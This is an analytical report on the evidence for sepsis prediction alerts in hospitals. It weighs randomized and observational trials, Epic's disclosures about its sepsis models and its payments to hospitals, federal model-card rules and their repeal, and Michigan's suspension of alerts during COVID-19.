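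The alert made no detectable difference. Within three hours, 35% of patients in the alert group had new antibiotic orders, compared with 37% in the control group (p = 0.53). Deaths, transfers to intensive care and fluid treatment did not differ either. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in antibiotic orders runs from about 8 percentage points lower with the alert to 4 points higher. That rules out a large increase in prescribing, but the trial was much too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

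The first version of Epic's model (v1) did better in a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng et al., 2022) compared 598 emergency patients whose scores reached the alert threshold between August and December 2019. The software showed emergency staff a flag and notified a pharmacist for 285 of them, and recorded the alert without notifying anyone for the other 313.

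| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics, hours | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |
| Return to the emergency department or hospital within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

The figures for deaths and returns come from *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a presentation to Ohio hospitals. The result is encouraging, but chance could explain it, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in deaths runs from roughly 8 percentage points fewer to 0.4 more.

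It is also doubtful that faster antibiotics account for the extra 1.6 days at home. The correlation between time to antibiotics and days alive and out of hospital was −0.18, so differences in timing explained about 3% of the variation between patients. This correlation may understate the benefit of speed, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. The notification may also have helped in other ways, such as by bringing a pharmacist into the patient's care.

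The trial allocated patients by the last digit of an internal ID number. This is less rigorous than true randomization, but it probably introduced little bias, because the digit is unrelated to how ill a patient is and the software applied the rule automatically. The same doctors treated both groups, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

Other trials point in different directions:

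- *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, describes a trial of a machine-learning alert at a single center in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care.
- *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another review, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock that used two machine-learning models. Patients received the early treatment it was meant to prompt in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it. It had no material effect on shock or on the timing of antibiotics.
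- *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial of pages to clinicians about patients who had suspected sepsis and were at risk of missing part of the three-hour treatment bundle. The pages raised full compliance from 17.1% to 22.7% (difference 5.6 points, 95% CI 1.4 to 9.8). Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without them, though the trial was too small to settle whether compliance affects deaths.
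- Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of a machine-learning alert in 142 intensive care patients, which found fewer deaths and shorter stays. With so few patients, a handful of deaths either way could change the result.

Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomized trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert (odds ratio 0.84), but the 95% confidence interval, 0.60 to 1.18, includes both a very large benefit and a moderate harm. Patients in the alert groups got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, which could also be chance. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend screening for sepsis and that guideline writers should reconsider their advice. But they searched for trials only up to June 2024, and by far the largest one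 came out that December.

### A trial with 60,000 patients

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used no machine learning. It notified the nurse and doctor when a patient screened positive on qSOFA, a rule based on three bedside signs.

The trial, called SCREEN, had a stepped-wedge design. At first, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards. Every two months or so, the researchers switched it on for another five wards, in random order, until every ward had it. This design suits a hospital that plans to introduce an alert everywhere. The drawback is that patients without the alert mostly come from earlier months than patients with it.

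Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the detailed results. In the last column, a figure below 1 means that, after adjustment, the outcome was less common with the alert. The figures for deaths and blood pressure drugs are relative risks, and the others are odds ratios.

| | Alert visible (29,442 patients) | Alert silent (30,613 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
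| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest ("code blue") | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

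About the same share of patients died with and without the alert, yet the adjusted result is a 15% reduction in the risk of death. This looks suspicious, but it can happen when conditions change during a trial. Here is an invented example in which the later months are more dangerous for everyone:

| | Early months | Later months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the alert | 480 deaths in 20,000 (2.4%) | 400 deaths in 10,000 (4.0%) | 880 deaths in 30,000 (2.9%) |
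| With the alert | 204 deaths in 10,000 (2.0%) | 680 deaths in 20,000 (3.4%) | 884 deaths in 30,000 (2.9%) |

The alert reduces deaths by 15% in each period, but the totals don't show this because most patients with the alert were treated when the risk was higher. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so its later months fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The alert group had more patients with COVID-19 on admission (11.8%, against 5.2% in the control group) and more with weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%), so some adjustment was clearly necessary.

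It is much harder to know whether the adjustment was right. A model for this kind of trial typically has to assume that time affected all the wards similarly, but the pandemic may have affected them differently. The hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units during surges, and the researchers left those periods out. The trial also had no direct comparison at the start, when no ward had the alert, or at the end, when every ward had it. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate because the result depends so heavily on the model.

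*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique in Sensible Medicine, argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. It calls the benefit "minuscule" and calculates from the raw figures that hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. That calculation is wrong, because the raw death rate was slightly higher with the alert, so the raw figures show no benefit. The adjusted figures imply one death prevented for every 206 patients screened (95% CI 140 to 425). That would be a large benefit from a pop-up message, so the dispute is about whether to believe the adjustment.

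A better point in the critique is that SCREEN counted only deaths in the hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

The reported benefit also seems too large to come from the small increase in treatment. One death prevented per 206 patients would mean about 140 lives saved in the alert group, where 4,299 patients triggered an alert. Compared with similar patients on the silent wards, about 330 more of these patients had fluids ordered within 12 hours, and about 370 more got new antibiotics during their stay. Staff may also have treated other patients sooner or watched them more closely, which these counts would not show. NEJM Journal Watch notes that ward clinicians were trained on the alerts and how to respond, so the trial tested the training and the alert together.

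SCREEN is nonetheless the best evidence that sepsis alerts can reduce deaths. In a simple pooled analysis weighted by precision, its estimate would get more than ten times the weight of the seven earlier trials combined. Any updated review will therefore probably report that alerts save lives, based largely on one trial of a simple rule during a pandemic.

### Prompt confirmation and the TREWS study

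The best-known claims that *machine-learning* alerts save lives come from nonrandomized studies. The largest of these examined TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics.

Patients were less likely to die in the hospital when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. After adjustment for how patients presented and how sick they were, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% CI 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms (9.4 to 27.0).

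The reduction of nearly a fifth in sepsis deaths often credited to TREWS comes from comparing patients whose clinicians responded quickly to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study did not compare hospitals or patients with and without TREWS. Clinicians may respond quickly for reasons unrelated to the software.

An alert might fire for a woman with pneumonia and a high fever, and for an 85-year-old man whose only symptom is confusion. The woman's doctor probably suspected sepsis already and can confirm her alert quickly. The man's alert may go unconfirmed for hours while his doctor considers a stroke or a drug reaction. If he is more likely to die, prompt confirmation will look protective even if the alert made no difference to either patient. Staffing could have a similar effect. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven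 effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert went unanswered may have had an overwhelmed care team, which is dangerous with or without an alert.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because staff tend to see the sickest-looking patients first. Those patients die more often, which would make prompt confirmation look worse than it is. Adjusting for severity removes some of both biases, but only as far as the record includes what the doctor saw.

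The researchers described their result as an association. Roy Adams, who led the study and specializes in causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. That careful adjustment makes the study better than most, but it can't account for factors nobody recorded, such as how busy the doctor was or how obvious the infection looked. The study is good evidence that ignoring a correct alert is a bad sign for the patient, but much weaker evidence that installing TREWS would lower a hospital's death rate.

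### COMPOSER before and after

COMPOSER, the model from the University of California San Diego, has the most-cited before-and-after result. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to estimate the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER uses a method called conformal prediction to assign its "indeterminate" label.

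Before the software uses a score, it checks how closely the patient's data resemble its training cases, and it sends no alert if they differ too much. A heart rate typed in as 800, for example, should lead to no prediction instead of a false alarm.

The software recalculated the score every hour at the two emergency departments that used it. The team chose a threshold meant to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier tests, about 20% of alerts at that threshold had been correct. Each alert listed the main factors behind the score. Patients who had already started the sepsis bundle did not trigger alerts, a sensible rule because it directs alerts to patients whose care they could still change.

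Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the alert went live with 1,152 from the five months after. They reported a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths among patients with sepsis. Most readers would take this to mean that deaths were 17% lower than before, but the comparison was with a forecast:

| | Hospital deaths among sepsis patients |
|---|---|
| Before the alert | 10.3% |
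| Forecast for the five months without the alert | 11.4% (95% CI 9.8–13.0) |
| Actual rate with the alert | 9.5% |

Mortality actually fell by 0.8 percentage points after the alert was introduced, or about 8% in relative terms, and that drop could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from a forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The researchers estimated how mortality had moved with season, patient volume, age, severity, other illnesses and COVID-19 before the alert, then projected it forward.

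There is good reason to expect a rise, because the alert went live in December and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the researchers had data from only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic, which is weak evidence for predicting a third.

An increase in the number of patients counted as having sepsis may also have affected the result. The emergency departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 a day afterwards. Deaths among them stayed at roughly three every four days, so the death rate fell because the departments recorded more sepsis patients.

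The death rate could fall without the alert saving anyone. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a blood culture and given several days of antibiotics. An alert that leads doctors to treat more patients with mild infections would add survivors to the count and lower the death rate. Winter infections could also explain the increase in sepsis cases. The researchers found no difference in organ failure scores, lactate levels or other illnesses between the two periods. This is evidence against a large influx of milder cases, but a modest one might not show up in those averages.

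The improvement in treatment also looks small next to the claimed benefit. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived than forecast. About 58 more patients than forecast received the full sepsis bundle (53.4% compliance, against a forecast of 48.4%), but only about 21 more got antibiotics within the required window. Some patients may have been treated sooner within that window, but it would be surprising if such small changes in care saved 22 lives. The confidence interval for the fall in mortality (0.3 to 3.5 percentage points) includes as few as three or four lives saved, which seems more plausible.

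Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, a safety-net hospital, but not at the other, which takes more complex cases. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the second hospital may have been too ill for faster treatment to help. They also raise the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know they are being watched. The team had spent six months preparing the staff, and gave nurses frequent feedback once the alert was live.

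Boussina and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the study doesn't allow definitive conclusions about cause, that they had no comparison hospital for the same period, and that the benefit might fade once the novelty wears off. But they report that no other quality improvement projects were under way at the time. They call for randomized trials at several centers.

Many other studies of sepsis screening have the same problem, but worse. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a systematic review of screening mostly by nurses, found that 11 of 17 studies had introduced screening along with another change, most often a new treatment protocol. If deaths then fall, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Sepsis death rates also tend to fall over time anyway, as Tarabichi told the Ohio hospitals, perhaps because care improves or hospitals diagnose milder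 cases.

Pooling confounded studies makes an estimate more precise but no less biased. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* linked alerts to a 19% lower risk of death, according to AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*, a news item from an organization of nurse leaders. The meta-analysis covered 22 studies and 19,580 patients, but only one of the studies was a randomized trial.

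### Why a weak model can still speed up treatment

The Cleveland trial suggests that accuracy alone does not determine whether a sepsis alert is useful. It used the same model that had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, and patients still got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

Tarabichi's explanation, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, is that the accuracy studies tested the score "in isolation", whereas MetroHealth used it to help its staff respond to sepsis. Accuracy studies measure how well scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest, while the trial tested whether showing staff the score changed what they did. The Cleveland alert was also limited to the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to pick out than on the wards.

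MetroHealth ran v1 silently for nine months before switching the alert on. The alert would have fired before antibiotics in 54% of cases, so there was some room to give them sooner. The hospital also found a sensitivity of 89.5%, which isn't comparable to Michigan's 33%. MetroHealth tested whether the score identified patients who would die or spend three days in intensive care, among people whom doctors already suspected of having an infection. That is easier than finding sepsis nobody has suspected.

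Part of the gain had little to do with prediction, because it came after the doctor had already decided to treat. Once antibiotics were ordered, patients in the alert group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours in the control group, probably because a pharmacist knew about the patient and got the drug ready. The alert also shortened the time from alert to order, from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and here the flag itself may have helped. But the trial can't show whether a simpler trigger, such as a SIRS rule, would have worked as well with the same pharmacists.

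SCREEN's result is similarly puzzling, since qSOFA misses many sepsis cases. One explanation is that the trial compared the rule with no visible alert, which is easy to improve on. Another is that patients who are breathing fast, have low blood pressure and seem confused need a doctor whatever the cause. An alert that brings a nurse to someone who is bleeding internally would count as a false alarm in an accuracy study, but it might save the patient's life. SCREEN counted deaths from every cause, so it would have captured this benefit.

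Scott and colleagues' trial suggests that, conversely, machine-learning predictions do not help if care stays the same. None of these trials compared a learned model with a simple rule, so they can't show how many more lives better accuracy would save. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes a completed trial that tested whether SIRS alerts work better when they go to nurses, prescribing clinicians or both.

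### Harm from unnecessary treatment

If an alert leads doctors to treat more people, some of those people will not have sepsis. Tarabichi's presentation describes a precedent in pneumonia care, where a quality measure for giving antibiotics quickly led to misdiagnoses and overuse of the drugs.

The Cleveland trial found no sign of this. Antibiotic use was about the same in both groups (68% and 70%), as were fluid volumes and diagnoses of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Doctors who reviewed charts without knowing the patients' groups found no unexpected harm. The trial could have detected a large increase in antibiotic use, but with 598 patients it was too small to detect a difference in *C. difficile*, which is much less common.

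In SCREEN, which was large enough to detect a difference, the alert group had 30% higher odds of *C. difficile* infection after adjustment, or roughly one more infection for every 700 patients screened. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% got new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72% when they could not. Across all patients, though, the average number of days without antibiotics was nearly identical in the two groups, and fewer patients in the alert group picked up resistant bacteria. The alert may have led doctors to start more courses of antibiotics and stop them sooner.

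The increase in kidney replacement therapy is more worrying. The adjusted result implies about one additional patient on it for every 145 screened, which is more than the number of deaths prevented. Sensible Medicine attributes this to overtreatment. COVID-19 could also explain it, because the disease often damages the kidneys and was more common in the alert group. Patients whom the alert kept alive may also have later needed dialysis. But both results come from the same trial and similar adjustments, so it would be inconsistent to accept the fall in deaths and dismiss the rise in kidney replacement therapy as a product of the pandemic.

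Most studies of machine-learning models have not looked for such harms. Boussina and colleagues did not measure how COMPOSER's alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, though by their earlier figures about four in five alerts would be for such patients.

Even when doctors themselves suspect sepsis, many patients may not need the full treatment. In the trial that tested pages about the treatment bundle, about two thirds of patients had no bacteria in any culture, and doctors stopped antibiotics early in about a third. A negative culture doesn't rule out sepsis, but the early stops suggest that doctors often changed their minds within days. An alert that hurries the first dose leaves them less time to reconsider before giving it.

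## What did vendors disclose about their models, and to whom?

A hospital deciding in 2019 whether to switch on Epic's first sepsis model (v1) had no published independent test to consult. It had to rely on Epic's own documents, which were available to Epic customers but not to patients, outside researchers or hospitals that used another company's record system.

### What Epic showed its customers

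The main document, which the University of Michigan calls the model's information sheet, gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. After the Michigan study appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that customers had "complete transparency into the sepsis model". Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. Customers could also find accuracy measurements and information about the model's training on UserWeb, Epic's website for customers.

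Epic disclosed a fair amount about v1. Because the model was a logistic regression, an administrator who opened the formula could have seen that it used antibiotic orders and how much weight it gave them. The AUROC was harder to interpret without knowing which patients Epic counted as having sepsis, what time it assigned to the onset, and which scores it included.

The Michigan researchers objected to how such figures circulated. Fierce Healthcare quotes them as writing that the growth of proprietary models had led to "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", which might not reflect how the models performed in practice. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* reports that their lead investigator also wanted people to better understand the inner workings of these tools.

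Epic's reply addresses only part of this complaint. Customers could read the documents, but a peer reviewer would probably have asked about the outcome label and the timing of the scores before anyone relied on them. Confidentiality also made it harder for hospitals to learn from one another. Epic said 170 customers used v1. If 20 of them had tested it on their own patients and found AUROCs near 0.65, each might have blamed its own data or its unusually sick patients, because it could compare its result only with Epic's range.

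An editorial published with the Michigan study, by authors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, said hospitals share responsibility for testing such models. It said they should support data scientists who can do this, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. But it warned that more complex models might be impossible to test locally. In that case, developers would have to publish a model's performance, its variables and the settings in which it was tested, or provide code and data on request.

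Critics made similar complaints about other Epic products, including its Deterioration Index. *AI Transparency Case Study 1* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, cites an article on how the index got into hundreds of hospitals without extensive peer review.

### Payments to hospitals

In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study appeared, the medical news site STAT published an investigation of Epic's algorithms. It found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The money came through an "honor roll" program that Epic launched in 2017. Hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

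Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals reported benefits for patients, but only after spending at least a year refining the model.

Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law center at Harvard, told STAT that Epic had not made public how it chose hospitals for the honor roll or calculated the payments. He also thought the payments made Epic's boasts about adoption rates less meaningful. Michael Pencina, the director of Duke AI Health, told STAT that "Epic and other developers have used the environment to their advantage".

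Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that it didn't charge for the sepsis model. It said the honor roll required a sepsis prediction model because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals. Epic added that hospitals could also meet the requirement with another vendor's model or one they built themselves.

If the program worked that way, Epic's payments did not strictly require hospitals to choose its own sepsis model. But a hospital that already used Epic's records system could meet the requirement most easily by switching on Epic's free model. Neither account suggests that the hospital had to show the model was accurate.

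The payments make v1's popularity weak evidence of its quality. A hospital that heard hundreds of others used v1 might have assumed that those hospitals had checked it, but some may have switched it on partly for the money. The payments don't prove, however, that any hospital adopted a model it would otherwise have rejected.

Epic's public claims about patient outcomes were also hard to interpret. The company told Becker's that Prisma Health had reduced sepsis mortality by 22% after using the model, but in its reply to the Michigan study it had given Prisma's reduction as 4%. Both figures could be right if mortality fell by 4 percentage points from about 18%, but Epic did not explain the difference in either statement.

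### What Epic disclosed about the second version

The public first learned details of v2 from documents that STAT obtained in 2022. They showed the changes to the definition of sepsis, the use of antibiotic orders and local training. Epic then told Becker's Hospital Review that it had released the new model to customers that August and that the upgrade was meant to improve the software.

Epic explained the new definition by saying Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". This may be true of the early work, since Epic began developing predictive models in 2014 and the definition dates from 2016, but Epic didn't release v1 until 2018. In the explanation Becker's reported, Epic also didn't address the reduced reliance on antibiotic orders, a change that mattered at least as much. Asked about false alarms, Epic said customers had been able to tailor the model to their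 own practice.

Much more is public about v2 now than was public about v1 in 2019, largely because outside researchers have published it. For example, Wong and colleagues reported Epic's advice about scores from the first hour of a visit.

Epic's own accuracy figures for v2 are still hard to trace. Wong and colleagues got them from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025, which readers can't consult to find out which three sites Epic used, how it defined sepsis there, or whether it included scores from after treatment had begun. The four-site study broadly supported the figures, but v1's figures had also looked respectable, and readers could not have told from the numbers alone which set was reliable.

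Epic has made it easier for hospitals to produce their own figures. In 2024 it released *seismometer*, an open-source software package for evaluating predictive models. A hospital supplies a model's past scores and the patients' recorded outcomes. The software calculates measures such as sensitivity and PPV at different thresholds and compares the results between groups of patients, for example by age or race. Hospitals can use it on other companies' models as well as Epic's. Anyone can inspect how it does the calculations, which should make results from different hospitals easier to compare.

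Each hospital still has to decide which patients had sepsis, when it began and which scores to count, so two hospitals could run the same software and get results that aren't comparable. The open code covers only the evaluation, not the sepsis model, and hospitals don't have to publish poor results.

### The federal disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification program for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. A final rule from ONC (2024), known as HTI-1, added disclosure requirements for predictive tools in certified software.

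The rule covers tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That includes both of Epic's sepsis models. Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. They include:

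- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it is for, and for which patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Developers must make this information available to the software's users in plain language, on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They must also manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date.

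Mintz describes the purpose of HTI-1 as helping users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe, and the rule sets no minimum accuracy. The rule gives the information only to users of the software, so a patient or a researcher at another hospital gains no right to see it. It doesn't cover sepsis products that run outside certified software, though the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears.

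For Epic's customers, HTI-1 may have changed less than it seems to, because Epic said they could already read about v1's accuracy and training on UserWeb. Mainly, they no longer depended on Epic's willingness to share that information. More than 100 organizations were still using v1 in August 2025, eight months after the requirement took effect. This suggests that disclosure alone won't quickly remove a weak model from use, although some organizations may have read the attributes and kept v1 because switching models takes work.

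### The decision to remove the rule

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish these requirements as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven. The proposal was open for comment until February 27, 2026.

ONC finalized HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It kept 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove but still removed the source attributes. The rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep reviewing the information about them, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, these requirements end on December 28, 2026.

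ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the attributes, often called "model cards", while caring for patients. The proposal had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC also argued that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

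The EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention the model cards.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards. Some commenters argued that the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor the software needed the information, and that bedside clinicians had never been its main readers. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the model cards to nutrition labels.

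The opponents have the better argument about who needs the information. A nurse answering an alert can do nothing with a description of v1's training data, but a hospital's sepsis committee could use it to ask why the model had been trained on billing codes before any nurse saw an alert. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence of whether the requirement was useful. ONC is right, though, that there was little evidence of benefit. Developers had been providing the attributes for only about a year when ONC made its proposal.

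The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't separate out the cost of the model cards. It is the total of about $108 million in savings a year, continuing forever and discounted at 7% a year. A developer that has tested its model properly should already have most of the information for a model card, so presenting it and keeping it current probably account for much of the cost.

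Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. A large health system may well obtain them this way, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, especially with the company that supplies its whole records system.

### Would open code have exposed the faults sooner?

Vendors have three main arguments for limiting what they publish about their models. One is intellectual property. A competitor could copy a logistic regression from a list of its inputs and weights, so publishing them gives away most of the product. This is a serious concern for a company that makes its money by selling a sepsis model. The argument is weaker for v1, which Epic supplied free and whose formula administrators at 170 customers could already see. It also doesn't justify withholding performance results such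 as the AUROC, or the definition of sepsis onset, since nobody can rebuild a model from these.

Vendors can also argue that people misuse raw figures, but the remedy is to publish results from several hospitals and explain how the vendor calculated them. Epic objected to Michigan's choice of threshold, and one hospital's results can mislead another. Keeping figures private doesn't prevent misreading, because a hospital could just as easily misread the AUROC range on Epic's private information sheet.

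The third argument is that hospitals need to tune a model before anyone can judge it fairly. This is persuasive mainly for v2. Once hospitals have retrained v2 on their own records, no single set of weights or accuracy figure describes every hospital's version. Epic could still publish results for the untuned version, which some hospitals use.

Open code might not have exposed v1's faults much sooner. Administrators could see the formula, including the antibiotic orders, but no independent validation appeared until 2021. They couldn't tell from the formula that Epic had fitted the weights to billing codes, which was the other fault. The Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy from stored scores and patient records, which did not require seeing the formula.

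The strongest reason to think otherwise is that Epic showed the formula only to its customers. If Epic had published it in 2018, researchers at hospitals with other records systems could have run v1 on their own patients, and many more people could have questioned the antibiotic input. A critical test might then have appeared a year or two earlier. Publishing v2 would be less likely to speed up criticism in this way, because reading a long series of decision trees reveals little about how well they work together, so researchers would have to run the model on patient data.

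Open performance data would probably have revealed the faults in v1 sooner, but only if Epic had included the label and the timing of the scores. A higher AUROC from more hospitals would have reassured people without revealing either fault. The most useful disclosure would have been a table like the one Kamran and colleagues published in 2024, which showed accuracy before and after doctors began ordering tests and treatment. Epic could have produced such a table before releasing v1 if its development records included the times of doctors' orders.

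## How have hospitals monitored, adjusted, replaced or switched off these tools?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model (v1), three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses were reporting more alerts than they could cope with. This is the best-documented case of a hospital suspending a sepsis model. The hospital acted on what its staff were seeing on the wards, more than a year before Michigan's researchers published their own test of v1.

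### The suspension at Michigan

The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients so much that the model was producing spurious alerts. This letter is a first-hand account, because its co-author Karandeep Singh chaired the committee. Another co-author, Suchi Saria, was at Bayesian Health, which sells a rival model.

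The letter attributes the problem to dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the data it receives differ from the data used to build it. Before the pandemic, a hospital patient with a fever and fast breathing quite often had bacterial sepsis. In April 2020 the same signs often meant COVID-19, but the model's weights had not changed.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients in February and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. In April the hospital has 100 similar patients plus 80 with COVID-19 whose vital signs look much the same. The model flags all 180, but still only 30 have bacterial sepsis, so its PPV for bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17%.

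Nobody at Michigan seems to have measured such a fall before the committee acted. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Singh as saying that nurses had reported alert levels that "felt untenable". *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, published in November 2021, counted v1's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, in New York, Boston and St. Louis. It used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

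| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the rise in alerts per patient came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 or so daily alerts must have come from sicker patients, the model misclassifying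 patients with COVID-19, or both.

The study doesn't show which, because the researchers did not check how many alerts were correct. The claim that the alerts were spurious therefore rests on the committee's judgment. It also depends on the definition of sepsis, since a patient whose lungs are failing because of a virus has both an infection and organ dysfunction, and may well meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

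The committee had good reason to act either way. The researchers point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and antibiotics do not treat COVID-19. Raising the alert threshold would have been a milder step, but v1 already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6.

Michigan later turned v1's alerts back on. The letter says the committee decommissioned the model, but Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems in their study, including Michigan, used v1 for live alerts until they introduced Epic's second version (v2). Michigan's v2 results begin in November 2024. For some time before then, its staff were getting alerts from a model whose AUROC the hospital's own researchers may already have measured at 0.63.

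### Slower kinds of dataset shift

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured a slower change by comparing an intensive care sepsis model's accuracy in 2008 to 2010, the years its training data came from, with its accuracy in 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients admitted in the later period, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have at its earlier accuracy. Unlike a pandemic, a change of that size would probably go unnoticed in a busy unit unless staff measured it.

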